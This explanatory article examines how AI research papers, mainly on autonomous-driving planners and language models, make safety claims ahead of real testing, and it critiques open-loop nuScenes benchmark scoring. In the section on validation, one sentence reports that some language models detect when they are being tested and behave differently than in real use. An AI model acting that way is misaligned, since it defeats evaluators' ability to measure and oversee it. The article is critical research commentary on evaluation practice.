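# Safety claims in AI research papers before empirical validation

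## What is a safety claim, and when does it come before the evidence?

Many research papers on artificial intelligence (AI) make claims about safety. A paper on self-driving cars may say that its new planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, will cause fewer crashes. A paper on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may say that its training method will stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. Some research teams have tested the claim they make. Others have tested something close to it, argued for it without testing it, or mentioned it in the first paragraph and then measured something else. The word "safe" looks the same in all of these papers, so readers have to check what supports it.

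### Claims, framing and tests

A *safety claim* is a statement in a paper that a method or system reduces the chance or severity of harm, or that it is safe enough for some use. *Safety framing* is the presentation of work as safety research in the title, the method's name, the abstract or the motivation, whether or not the authors tested safety. The framing can occur without the claim. For example, authors may open a paper on faster object detection with a true sentence about road deaths without saying how their detector affects them.

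*Empirical validation* is a test, under conditions that resemble the claimed use, that could have shown the safety claim to be false. The idea that a test must be able to refute a claim comes from Karl Popper's philosophy of science. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, applies it to AI and argues that a safety claim is a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, for which observed successes, however many, are no substitute. One demonstration is enough to show that a system can do something, but supporting a claim that it will not do something requires searching for cases where it does. Navaie therefore finds the 0.1% of cases that failed more informative than a benchmark score of 99.9%.

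Validation requires realistic conditions because systems behave differently in different settings. A planner that works on dry streets may fail in snow. Some language models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently than they would in real use. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 reached that conclusion, and Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, cite it as one reason to distrust published safety scores. (NeurIPS is one of the main machine learning conferences.) Validation is therefore a matter of degree. Navaie grants that no finite set of tests can cover a general-purpose system, because nobody can list everything that people might ask of it.

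Vishwarupe and colleagues also distinguish descriptive from normative claims. "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench" is, taken alone, descriptive because it reports a score on a public set of harmful requests. "Model poses low risk to critical infrastructure per our evaluation" is normative because it is a judgment about whether the risk is acceptable. They count a claim as normative if authors use it in the abstract, conclusion or policy implications to argue for a deployment decision, the crossing of a threshold or the adequacy of a safeguard. The 94% score can therefore become normative if it is used this way, and Vishwarupe and colleagues themselves classify HarmBench scores as normative claims, presumably because developers so often use them to justify a release.

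A statement like "this planner reduces crashes" falls somewhere between reporting a test score and claiming that a system is "safe enough". It is a factual claim about harm, so good enough evidence could settle it. Evidence alone could never establish that the planner is "safe enough", because somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and to whom.

### What a claim can rest on

Authors can support a safety claim in several ways, and each leaves something open.

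| Kind of support | What the authors offer | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Reasons why the method should reduce harm | Nobody has looked |
| Proof under stated assumptions | A theorem that a certain failure cannot happen if the assumptions hold | The assumptions fail in use |
| Benchmark | A score on a fixed set of cases, such as harmful prompts or recorded drives | The cases differ from real use, or the score tracks something other than harm |
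| Simulation | Results from an artificial world in which the system acts | Simulated drivers and sensors behave better than real ones |
| Field trial | Results from real use on a small scale | Rare harms never show up |
| Deployment record with a comparison group | Harm in ordinary use, set against harm without the system | The comparison group faced easier or harder conditions |

A deployment record also needs exposure data, such as miles driven or number of uses, to turn a count of incidents into a rate. In *open-loop evaluation* of a driving system, researchers compare its planned path with a recorded human drive, and nothing in the recording reacts to the plan. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the system drives, in simulation or on the road, and its actions change what happens next.

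Robotics reviewers roughly rank the kinds of support in the table, with argument at the bottom, but they can still accept work that lacks the strongest kind. CoRL's *Instruction for Reviewers* (2026), written for a leading conference on robot learning, ranks tests on real hardware as the strongest evidence for a method meant for physical robots, followed by a credible transfer from simulation to a real robot. It tells reviewers to be sceptical of strong real-world claims supported only by simulation, but to apply this "fairly rather than mechanically". Theory and driving results from a realistic simulator can both be acceptable.

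The caution is right, because the kinds of support fail in different directions. Take a proof. One car follows another at 30 metres per second (about 108 km/h), and the car in front brakes as hard as it can. If the follower needs a reaction time *t* and brakes at rate *b*, while the leader brakes at rate *a*, the follower avoids a collision as long as the starting gap is at least

*vt* + *v*²/2*b* − *v*²/2*a*.

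If both cars brake at 8 metres per second squared and the follower reacts in half a second, the last two terms of the formula cancel and a gap of 15 metres is enough. Anyone can check this, and test driving would not make it more certain. But if worn tyres limit the follower to 5 metres per second squared, the required gap grows to almost 49 metres, and a car that keeps its "provably safe" 15 will hit the one in front. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about braking is false for this car, and an afternoon of rough trials with worn tyres could have revealed that.

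Evidence at the far end of the table has the same problem. A company may have millions of miles of real driving and still know little about safety if it compares motorway miles with a human crash rate that includes city streets. A small closed-loop simulation aimed at one known failure can then be a more severe test of a claim about that failure. Support for a claim should be judged by how well it fits the claim and how bad it would be to be wrong. Navaie states the second point as a principle, that the evidence should be more stringent when the failure is more severe and harder to reverse.

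### Four ways a claim gets ahead of its test

An invented abstract for a planner that does not exist shows how this happens. Its style will be familiar to anyone who reads these papers.

> Road crashes kill more than a million people a year. We present SafeLantern, a planner that learns from recorded human driving to avoid danger. On 6,000 recorded city scenes, SafeLantern has a third fewer collisions than the best earlier method. Our results show that learned planners can now drive safely in dense traffic.

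Suppose the results section adds that the earlier method's planned path overlapped another road user in 18 of the 6,000 scenes, and SafeLantern's in 12.

The opening sentence of the SafeLantern abstract is true but unconnected to anything the authors measured. It uses safety only as motivation, which is fine as long as readers can tell the motivation from a finding. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) praises the paper that introduced dropout, a training technique in which parts of a network switch off at random. That paper speculates at length about a likeness to sexual reproduction, but only in a section headed "Motivation". In the SafeLantern abstract, mentioning deaths in the first sentence makes the claim of "safely" in the last seem better supported, although there is no evidence for it in between.

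The name "SafeLantern" is also a safety claim, and readers see it before any results. The planner would have had the same name if it had overlapped other road users in 40 scenes. Later researchers have to repeat the name whenever they compare a planner with SafeLantern. Lipton and Steinhardt call such a name a suggestive definition, meaning a technical term coined from a word with an everyday meaning, so that it carries connotations nobody has argued for. They point to research on fairness, where words like "fairness" and "opportunity" came to denote simple statistics of a model's predictions, and they worry that this has misled policymakers about how easy it is to build such values into software.

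The last sentence of the abstract goes beyond the results, which cover 6,000 recorded scenes, to draw a conclusion about driving in dense traffic, which the planner has never done. Lipton and Steinhardt give a real example of the same problem, a paper that reported "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer". Dermatologists work in a wide range of circumstances and have to adapt when these change. The classifier had achieved a low error rate on test images drawn from the same distribution as its training images, which is a different and easier task.

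The "collisions" are cases where a planned path crossed the recorded position of another road user, which may be the easiest detail to miss. No vehicles actually crashed, so the count is a *proxy metric*, a quantity measured in place of harm. It can overstate or understate harm. Some of the 18 overlaps would never have become crashes, because the other driver would have braked. And a plan that swerves into an empty lane scores perfectly even if, on a real street, it would have startled a cyclist into the kerb. Language-model papers also use proxies, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, or the share of manipulative prompts that succeed in making it comply (the attack success rate). Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that differences in attack success rates between systems often come from how researchers measured them rather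 than from how good the attacks were.

The authors could have written this instead: "On 6,000 recorded scenes, our planner's paths crossed another road user's recorded position 12 times, against 18 for the best earlier method. We have not tested it in closed loop." The evidence fully supports this narrower claim. A claim made before it is tested can still be true. SafeLantern might turn out to be the safest planner ever built, but neither the authors nor the reader knows that yet.

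### An old complaint with new names

People in the field have complained about this for at least fifty years. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, which attacked habits that McDermott admitted to sharing. One of them was the "wishful mnemonic". McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question", and should instead call it G0034 and see whether anybody still believes that it understands something. Mitchell (2021) quotes the passage at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. If SafeLantern were renamed G0034 in the same way, its abstract would have only the six scenes out of 6,000 to support a claim of safety.

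McDermott also criticized researchers who treat a list of the faults in version one of a program as though it were a finished version two. Paine (2009), in a blog post that borrows McDermott's title, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, judged that this was still happening 33 years later, and not only in AI. Mitchell extends McDermott's criticism from programs to tests. Researchers name benchmarks after the skill they hope to measure, and when a program beats the human score on the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", a headline announces that a machine has outperformed people at understanding language. The same could happen with a benchmark that has "safety" in its name.

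McDermott was writing about intelligence. The vocabulary for safety came much later, when Scholl (2022), in a short LessWrong post titled *Safetywashing*, proposed that word by analogy with greenwashing, the practice of making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. (At least one reader remembered hearing the term among AI ethics researchers in 2018.) *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023), drafted independently and posted half a year later, defined the word as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that a company gives safety high priority. Vaintrob's examples include picking whichever idea of safety is most convenient, and setting up a safety team, showing it to the press and giving it little power. One harm Vaintrob lists is that a company has less reason to work on safety if a label already earns it the credit.

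Both posts were about how companies and projects present themselves. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used the word in a narrower, technical sense, for general capability gains that researchers report as safety gains. A researcher with good intentions can safetywash in this sense by choosing a benchmark on which more capable models score higher. Forum users still argue over whether the word accuses people of bad faith.

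A commenter under *Beware safety-washing* raised the better objection that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety, so people could use the word "safety-washing" to attack anyone who prefers a different approach. Vaintrob accepted that this was a good point, and it does count against using the word for whole research programmes. It has much less force against asking whether a single paper includes a test that could have counted against its claim, since people who disagree about everything else in AI safety can answer that by reading the methods section.

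The newest term, "sidepromising", comes from robotics and covers moral promises in general. *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts* (Jackson and Scott, 2026) defines it as developing harmful technology while using hypothetical future benefits to present it in a good light, and playing down or ignoring the harms. The paper's main example is search and rescue. Over 20 years, that phrase appeared in 155 papers at ICRA, a large robotics conference, and in about 192 at a conference on human-robot interaction. Authors used rescue to motivate work far removed from it, such as robots that express "emotions" through colour and sound.

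Jackson and Scott sort the doubtful cases into two groups. "Dual-use" rescuers search for people but don't rescue them, and a drone that can find a lost hiker can also find someone to kill. One image collection for training rescue drones includes people running away or who seem to be hiding under cars. "Implausible" rescuers are robots with no evident advantage over a dog, a human expert or an ordinary drone. Jackson and Scott ask only whether rescue is among the more likely uses of the work, and don't guess at anyone's sincerity.

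Jackson and Scott don't give the total number of papers at either conference, so their counts don't show how common sidepromising is. The counts also include papers that mention rescue in passing, as Jackson and Scott acknowledge. Sidepromising differs from an untested safety claim because it requires that the technology do harm, whereas SafeLantern may be harmless. In both cases, authors justify the work with a benefit they never examine.

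### Where somebody checks

AI researchers often release a paper as a *preprint*, a version made public before peer review, usually on the free online archive arXiv. Volunteer moderators there check that a submission is on topic and in proper scholarly form, but they don't review its claims. When arXiv began relying on outside peer review to filter survey articles and position papers in computer science, the news site The Decoder reported that the archive lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks. Ordinary research papers can still be posted without peer review.

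AI papers get their formal check at conferences, which fill much of the role that journals have in other fields. Volunteer reviewers read the paper and judge whether its claims hold up, the authors reply, and senior organisers decide whether to accept it. CoRL gave its reviewers four weeks in June and July 2026, gave authors a week in August to reply on a single page, and announced decisions on 4 September. NeurIPS (2026) asks its reviewers whether claims are "well supported", but the support can be theoretical or experimental. The organisers tell reviewers not to penalise a theory paper for having no experiments, and do not expect them to verify every line of a proof. NeurIPS also has a category for ideas too large to validate within one paper, though it still demands strong support for them. A safety claim can therefore pass review, within the rules, without empirical validation.

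Neither conference asks its reviewers to repeat the experiments, and reviewers mostly couldn't do so for the most consequential claims about language models. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that when developers report that an outside "red team", people hired to attack the system, found no dangerous capability, they almost never publish the protocol or the reasoning behind the danger threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues are arguing for a rule change, and they support this with examples of typical gaps, not a count. Independent researchers could check such claims after publication. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The estimate is shaky because it relies on ten papers and a single coder, and Navaie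 calculates that the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten papers did include a substantive discussion of their limitations.

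## How common are untested safety claims?

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI papers that make a safety claim without testing it. The closest is Navaie's pilot study of ten papers. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, which come from deliberately looking for failures. All four were about attacks or robustness, where finding failures is part of the topic. The other six, on training from human feedback or on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), reported no such results. Navaie is now working on a larger sample of at least 30 papers, with a second coder. For now, anyone who wants an estimate has to infer it from counts of other things.

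### What safety papers offer as evidence

The largest of these counts is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Its main question was whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities (no safety paper named these communities), but it also recorded the kind of evidence each paper used.

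A cheap model first assigned every paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, and put doubtful cases in safety or ethics. A later version of the same model then reread the 3,172 safety candidates with a longer prompt and removed those in which safety was only a minor topic. This left 2,182 safety papers, whose share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 (34 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (1,282).

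| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

A paper can count in several rows. The 0.8% for deployed systems comes to about 17 safety papers in six years, and the 0.4% for audits comes to about nine.

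An automated metric is a score that a program computes, and computing it can be a good test of a claim, so the first row doesn't mean that 94% of safety papers are untested. Suppose a team claims that its training method makes a model refuse more of the requests in a public set of harmful prompts. Running the model on those prompts and counting the refusals could show that the claim is false, and adding human participants wouldn't improve the test. Even for the broader claim that the model resists attackers, a program that tries thousands of prompts may be a harsher test than a few people hired for a week.

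The metric is not enough when the claim is about something it doesn't measure, such as whether fewer people come to harm after taking a chatbot's advice. Silva and Oduro didn't record what each paper claimed, so their data can't separate these cases. Some of the papers may not make a safety claim. About a third are on interpretability, and 37% of the safety abstracts don't describe any harm. The share of untested claims could therefore be higher or lower than 93.8%.

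The rows near the bottom are more informative because they show that hardly any of these papers offered evidence from ordinary use. A paper should have such evidence if it claims that a system is safe in ordinary use, but nobody has counted how many of these papers made that claim, and it may be few.

The codebook let the second model label a paper's evidence "argument only". The number of papers with that label would come closer to answering the question, but Silva and Oduro don't report it. They plan to release the data, so others may be able to look it up. Even then, the number would describe only abstracts, and authors can run a test without mentioning it there.

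Silva and Oduro's definition of safety is also narrow. It covers work on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Work on the robustness of a narrow vision model counts as reliability, and none of the ten conferences specialises in robots or vehicles, so a planner like SafeLantern would probably not be counted. The definition greatly affects which papers count as safety. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had classified papers from overlapping conferences under a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro's first step classified only 27% as safety and 63% as reliability or general machine learning.

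Then there is the step that removed the side notes. When a model from another developer repeated it, the two models agreed on 85% of papers, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.46. Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Most papers pass this step, so two coders would often agree by chance. A kappa of 0.46 implies a chance agreement of about 72%, and the observed 85% is a little under half of the way from there to 100%. That is moderate agreement on the usual scale. Another statistic, which handles uneven labels better, is 0.79, and when one author reviewed 34 disagreements, the original model's label was right in 29. This step is therefore somewhat unreliable but still useful. A more serious problem is that the agreement figures don't cover the evidence labels in the table above.

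The same step discarded 990 papers, which should be checked. Papers that mention safety in passing are a likely place to find safety framing without a safety test.

For driving, the nearest count is older and cruder. In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) searched publications from 2015 to 2020 for work on the safety of systems that contain machine learning. They found none at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium and only a couple at a second transport conference, although both had published many papers on using machine learning in vehicles. They had added these two conferences after 16 other venues did not show the gap they expected. In those venues, 38 papers used machine learning to design safety-critical systems and 36 studied the safety of systems containing it. They also sorted papers by topic, so a paper about a new planner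 could count as an application even if it included a decent collision test.

### Stronger words

Wording is easier to count than evidence. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) counted sensational words in NeurIPS abstracts, using a fixed list of words that advertise a paper's novelty, importance or rigour. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, or from about two to a little over three in a 200-word abstract.

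The rate also rose in arXiv papers outside machine learning, but more slowly. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) analysed 17 million papers and found that hype had increased in all 23 fields studied. It has risen steadily since 2000, and faster since 2023, when AI writing tools spread. Machine learning seems to be a strong case of a wider trend.

None of this shows how many safety claims are untested. Rangarajan and Krishnan's categories don't include safety, and a word list can't show whether a paper's evidence supports the words it uses. The list that Cunningham and colleagues used includes "robust", "significant" and "efficient", which all have ordinary technical meanings in machine learning. Conversely, a paper could score zero even if it claimed, in plain words, that its planner eliminates collisions.

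Reading the words in context works better, but it's slow. In *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023) did this for 62 papers that used machine learning to predict how cancer patients would fare. They checked each word like "excellent" or "accurate" against the study's aims, methods and results. They judged at least one word too strong in 35 of the papers.

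The trend in wording may have changed since 2024 because writing tools have changed. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked various language models to revise them to withstand peer review. GPT-4o retracted 0.2% of the claims and softened 15%. GPT-6-astra, the newest OpenAI model they tried, retracted 7.9% and softened 38%. When asked only to polish the text, none of the models added unsupported caveats.

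Two PhD students then compared GPT-6-astra's versions with the full papers. They found that most of the retractions corrected real overstatement, but that a careful reader would have learned nothing from most of the extra caveats. If many authors now revise this way, safety claims written in 2026 could sound more careful than those from 2024 without any additional testing. Less sensational wording would then be weak evidence that testing had improved.

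### Comparable claims in other fields

Researchers have compared claims with tests in two nearby areas, explainable AI and medical AI.

Explainable AI methods are supposed to let people understand why a model gave a certain answer, so the obvious way to test one is to try it on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested the method on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

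The division is correct, but 0.7% is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues didn't read the other 18,001 papers, and assumed that none contained a test with people. They searched for "human" or "user" shortly before one of a few words, which included "experiment", "evaluation" and "feedback" but not "study". They would have counted an abstract that reported "a user study with 40 radiologists" as having no human test, unless it also used one of the listed phrases.

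Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would only raise the figure to 7%. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences included an evaluation with users. Wells and Bednarz surveyed 25 papers and found that eight did. At good venues, the true share is probably closer to 20% than 1%, so most papers still lack this obvious test.

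Suh and colleagues read 237 papers whose language suggested human involvement and found that 109 (46%) had no human test of the explanations. In some of these, people had only helped to produce the training data. Other authors argued that their method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment. Of the 128 papers with a test, 13 didn't say how many people took part, and some teams only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, yes or no.

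Claims about medical AI are closer to safety claims, because a wrong diagnosis can hurt someone. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, BMJ, 2020) reviewed 81 studies that compared deep learning with doctors at reading medical images. In 61 of the abstracts, researchers claimed that the AI did at least as well as the doctors. Only nine of the 81 studies were prospective, meaning that the researchers set up the test before collecting the cases, and only six took place in a working clinic. Even if all six were among the 61, the other 55 claims (90%) were not based on a test in a working clinic.

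Whether those 55 claims were "untested" depends on how one reads them. The papers usually included a test comparing software with doctors on the same stored images. Such a test can support a claim about those images, but a claim that the software is ready for patients needs more evidence. Seven of the 81 papers claimed that the software was ready for patients, and five of those seven had no prospective test in a real clinic.

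*Systematic review finds "Spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (2023) covers 152 studies of medical prediction models built with machine learning. Twenty-one abstracts recommended the study's model for daily practice, and 20 of those studies had no external validation, which is a check on data from outside the group of patients used to build the model. The rate of untested recommendations in abstracts is therefore 95% if measured among the 21 abstracts that made one, or 13% if measured among all 152 studies. Counting only abstracts also misses many cases, since 74 studies recommended clinical use in the main text without external validation.

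A randomised trial can give a different result from earlier tests. Nagendran and colleagues found two completed randomised trials. In one, with 350 children at eye clinics in China, an AI system diagnosed cataracts with 87% accuracy, compared with 99% for senior consultants. The same system had scored 98% in an earlier trial without randomisation. In the other, doctors who used a polyp detector found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 29% of patients, compared with 20% without it.

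The 90% and 95% figures from medicine can't be carried over to AI safety. Medicine has an agreed next step after a promising result, so a reviewer can immediately see when it's missing. Nobody has settled what the equivalent of external validation would be for a claim that a language model won't deceive its users. Still, the medical counts make it hard to believe that researchers generally wait for stronger tests before making stronger claims. Overclaiming also occurs in machine learning. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) concludes that most comparisons between top models in the field lack the statistical support that "state of the art" implies.

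### How to count them directly

Parts of the method already exist. Ren and colleagues audited safety claims, but by benchmark rather than by paper. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited individual papers, but for claims about what AI can do. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) came closest to the comparison needed in *RIGOURATE*. They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine learning papers, matched each with evidence from the body of the same paper, and had eight language models score how far the claim went beyond the evidence. They compared the scores with two human experts' ratings on 30 of the claims, and agreement was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. That is encouraging, but the sample was small, and the papers were about machine learning in general.

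A count for safety could start with a random sample of papers that present themselves as safety work in the title, method name, abstract or motivation. It should include preprints, and cover driving and language models separately. For each paper, a coder would write down the strongest safety claim in the abstract, before opening the rest, and then the strongest support anywhere in the body. A rule fixed in advance would decide whether the two match. The rule should test how well the support fits the claim, and it could look like this:

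| Strongest claim in the abstract | Support that would match it |
|---|---|
| Safety appears only as motivation | None needed; record the paper as framing without a claim |
| A better score on a named safety test | That test, run as described |
| No failures of a certain kind under stated conditions | A proof from those conditions, or a search for failures within them |
| Less harm in real use | A trial under similar conditions that measures harm, or a proxy that others have shown to track harm |
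| Safe enough to deploy | The same, plus a stated limit on acceptable risk and enough exposure data to check it |

Under this rule SafeLantern's original abstract is a mismatch, and the narrower rewording is a match.

Two people should code every paper without seeing each other's answers, and a third should settle disagreements, as Dhiman and colleagues did. Coders will disagree most about proxies, because they have to judge whether anyone has shown that the proxy tracks harm. Publishing both sets of codes would let a reader with a stricter or looser rule redo the count.

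The sample need not be enormous. If a share *p* of *n* papers turn out to be mismatched, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If 30% of 400 papers are mismatched, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/400), or about 4.5 percentage points, so the true share is plausibly between 25.5% and 34.5%. With 30 papers, the minimum for Navaie's larger study, the margin would be about 16 points. All 400 papers must contain a safety claim, so if only half of the sampled abstracts make one, the coders must screen 800.

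Splitting the 400 evenly between the driving and language-model literatures would give a margin of about 6.4 points for each. The margin on the difference between them would be about nine points, so the study could detect a large gap but would probably miss a small one.

The formula covers only sampling error, and coding mistakes add further error. Suppose the final codes wrongly flag 10% of the sound papers and miss 10% of the mismatched ones. If the true rate were 30%, the measured rate would be 34%, which is tolerable. But if the true rate were 5%, the measured rate would be 14%, nearly three times too high. The coders should therefore practise on papers outside the sample until they agree well, and report how often they disagreed on the sampled papers.

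At 45 minutes a paper, two coders would need 600 hours for the 400, or roughly four months of one person's full-time work.

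## What stands behind "safe" in autonomous-driving papers?

Counting the safety claims that driving papers make before empirical validation would mostly require judging how well a low "collision rate" supports them. Some researchers support safety with a proof, as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping a safe distance. Companies with cars on public roads have crash records. A research team with a new planner often has neither, so it uses a benchmark. For "end-to-end" planners, which are single trained systems that turn camera images into a planned path, a common choice has been nuScenes, a public set of about 1,000 short recorded drives, mainly from Boston and Singapore.

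### How researchers score a planner on nuScenes

A test starts at some moment in a recorded drive. The planner receives the sensor data up to that moment and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. It returns six points where the car should be over the next three seconds, one for every half-second. Researchers then compare those points with the recording in two ways.

The *L2 error* is the straight-line distance in metres between a planned point (*x̂*, *ŷ*) and the point (*x*, *y*) where the human driver was at the same time:

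√((*x̂* − *x*)² + (*ŷ* − *y*)²).

To compute the *collision rate*, a program places a box the size of the car at each planned point and checks whether it overlaps the box around any recorded vehicle or pedestrian (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023, *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*).

Small choices in the scoring program can greatly change a planner's collision rate. One convention averages over all the points up to three seconds, and another uses only the last point. *VLGA* (Yao, Kurra and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-second collision rate of 0.18% for its planner under the first convention and 0.50% under the second. The usual program also divides the number of points where the car's box overlaps an obstacle by the total number of points, so a plan that hits a bus only at the last of its six points counts as a sixth of a collision. *Is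 Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) counts it as a whole collision. It also turns the car's box when the path turns, which earlier programs did not do.

As with SafeLantern's overlaps, no version of the score can count real collisions, because no car drives the planned path and the recorded traffic can't react to it.

Errors also never build up from one test to the next because, as Li and colleagues point out, each test starts from where the human driver was, even after a terrible plan. A planner that copied the human perfectly, except for drifting 10 cm to the left every half-second, would be off by 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 cm at its six points. Under the averaging convention, its error would be 0.15 m at one second, 0.25 m at two and 0.35 m at three. Its overall score would be 0.25 m, better than any planner that Zhai and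 colleagues compared. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm to spare on each side, so no single plan would leave the lane, but on a real road the drift would continue and the car would cross the line in just over four seconds.

### A planner with no cameras

Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu built a planner to test the benchmark. It is a small neural network that receives 21 numbers covering the car's last four positions and headings, its speed, its acceleration and the command. It has no camera or lidar (laser scanner) input and no information about other cars, pedestrians or the road.

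Its average L2 error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD-Base, a leading camera-based planner that also received the car's own motion. VAD-Base had a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but Zhai and colleagues note that this gap is only two or three samples out of 4,819. The rates correspond to roughly seven and nine samples, so chance could easily reverse the order.

Part of the explanation is that a car's motion over the next three seconds mostly continues its motion over the last few. The command also contains part of the answer, because researchers work it out from the recording rather than taking it from a navigation system. If the human's car ends up more than 2 m to the left within three seconds, the command is "turn left". Adding the command cut the network's error from 0.35 m to 0.29 m.

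The collision check also overcounted collisions, because it draws other road users on a grid of half-metre squares, which makes them slightly too large. It counted about 2% of the recorded human paths as collisions, although the drivers had hit nothing. With 0.6 m squares, the figure rose to 3%, an increase of one percentage point, which is 20 times the gap between the two planners.

Zhai and colleagues called their planner, which can't see the road, "an impractical toy" and expected planners that can see it to be much safer. Their result is evidence against the benchmark, because a test of safe driving should distinguish between the two.

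### Straight roads and missing kerbs

Later in 2023, Li and colleagues at Nanjing University and NVIDIA looked into why this happened. They found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where keeping the same speed and direction is usually enough. They also objected that Zhai's network received a human driver's past positions, so it was partly continuing a human's good driving. When they removed those positions, the network still matched the leading planners.

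They then fed VAD-Base blank images. It could no longer detect any objects, but its average L2 error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. Under their stricter scoring, its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, a large relative increase but only about ten more paths in 5,119. When they restored the camera images and halved the speed reported to the planner, the error rose to 3.19 m, because VAD-Base was planning mainly from its own speed.

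Camera images did matter when the planner had no direct information about its own motion. In that version, blanking the images raised the L2 error from 1.25 m to 4.33 m and the collision rate from 1.09% to 7.63%. So these planners can use camera images, but doing so improves their benchmark results little when their speed is also an input.

Li and colleagues added a third measure, the share of planned paths that cross the edge of the road. It changed the ranking:

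| Planner, given the car's own motion | L2 error | Collision rate | Road-edge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (cameras) | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD-Base (cameras) | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Network with no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Carry straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

UniAD has a higher L2 error than VAD-Base and the network without cameras, but it stays on the road best. It also has an optional last step that shifts the path away from other road users. The team found that in another version of UniAD, this step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the road-edge rate from 1.72% to 7.83%. The step made the planner more dangerous, but a paper that reported only collisions would present it as a safety gain.

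Li and colleagues acknowledge that the road-edge rate has faults too. Cars can legitimately drive over some of the marked edges, and a planner that hardly moves will rarely cross one. When they set VAD-Base's speed input to zero, it planned to stay almost still and got a road-edge rate of 1.23%, better than any planner in the table.

### The case for recorded drives

These results are a good reason to distrust nuScenes scores, but less of a reason to abandon open-loop tests. Recordings contain real people in real traffic, which simulators imitate poorly. The 2026 survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes open-loop tests as inexpensive, reproducible and useful for measuring how well a planner fits recorded driving or human preferences. It treats the scores only as supporting evidence, because they can't show accumulating errors, interaction with other drivers or recovery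 from a mistake.

Better data and scoring can fix some of the problems. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, also uses recorded drives, but its makers left out trivial scenes and scored each four-second plan on several things at once:

score = *NC* × *DAC* × (5*TTC* + 2*C* + 5*EP*) / 12.

*NC* stands for no at-fault collision and *DAC* for staying on the drivable area. Both multiply everything else, so failing either can reduce a scene's score to zero. The bracketed terms cover the time left before a possible collision (*TTC*), comfort (*C*) and progress along the route (*EP*). UniAD's last step would gain little here, since a path that avoids a car by leaving the road fails on *DAC*. But the other road users still follow their recorded tracks.

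Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, checked whether such scores predict how well planners drive in a simulator. Across eight planners with published results of both kinds, the rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means that both tests put the planners in the same order. For L2 error, they report −0.36 across seven planners, where −1 would be ideal because a low error is good, but the seven pairs of numbers they print give about −0.14. With so few planners, neither −0.36 nor −0.14 is distinguishable from zero.

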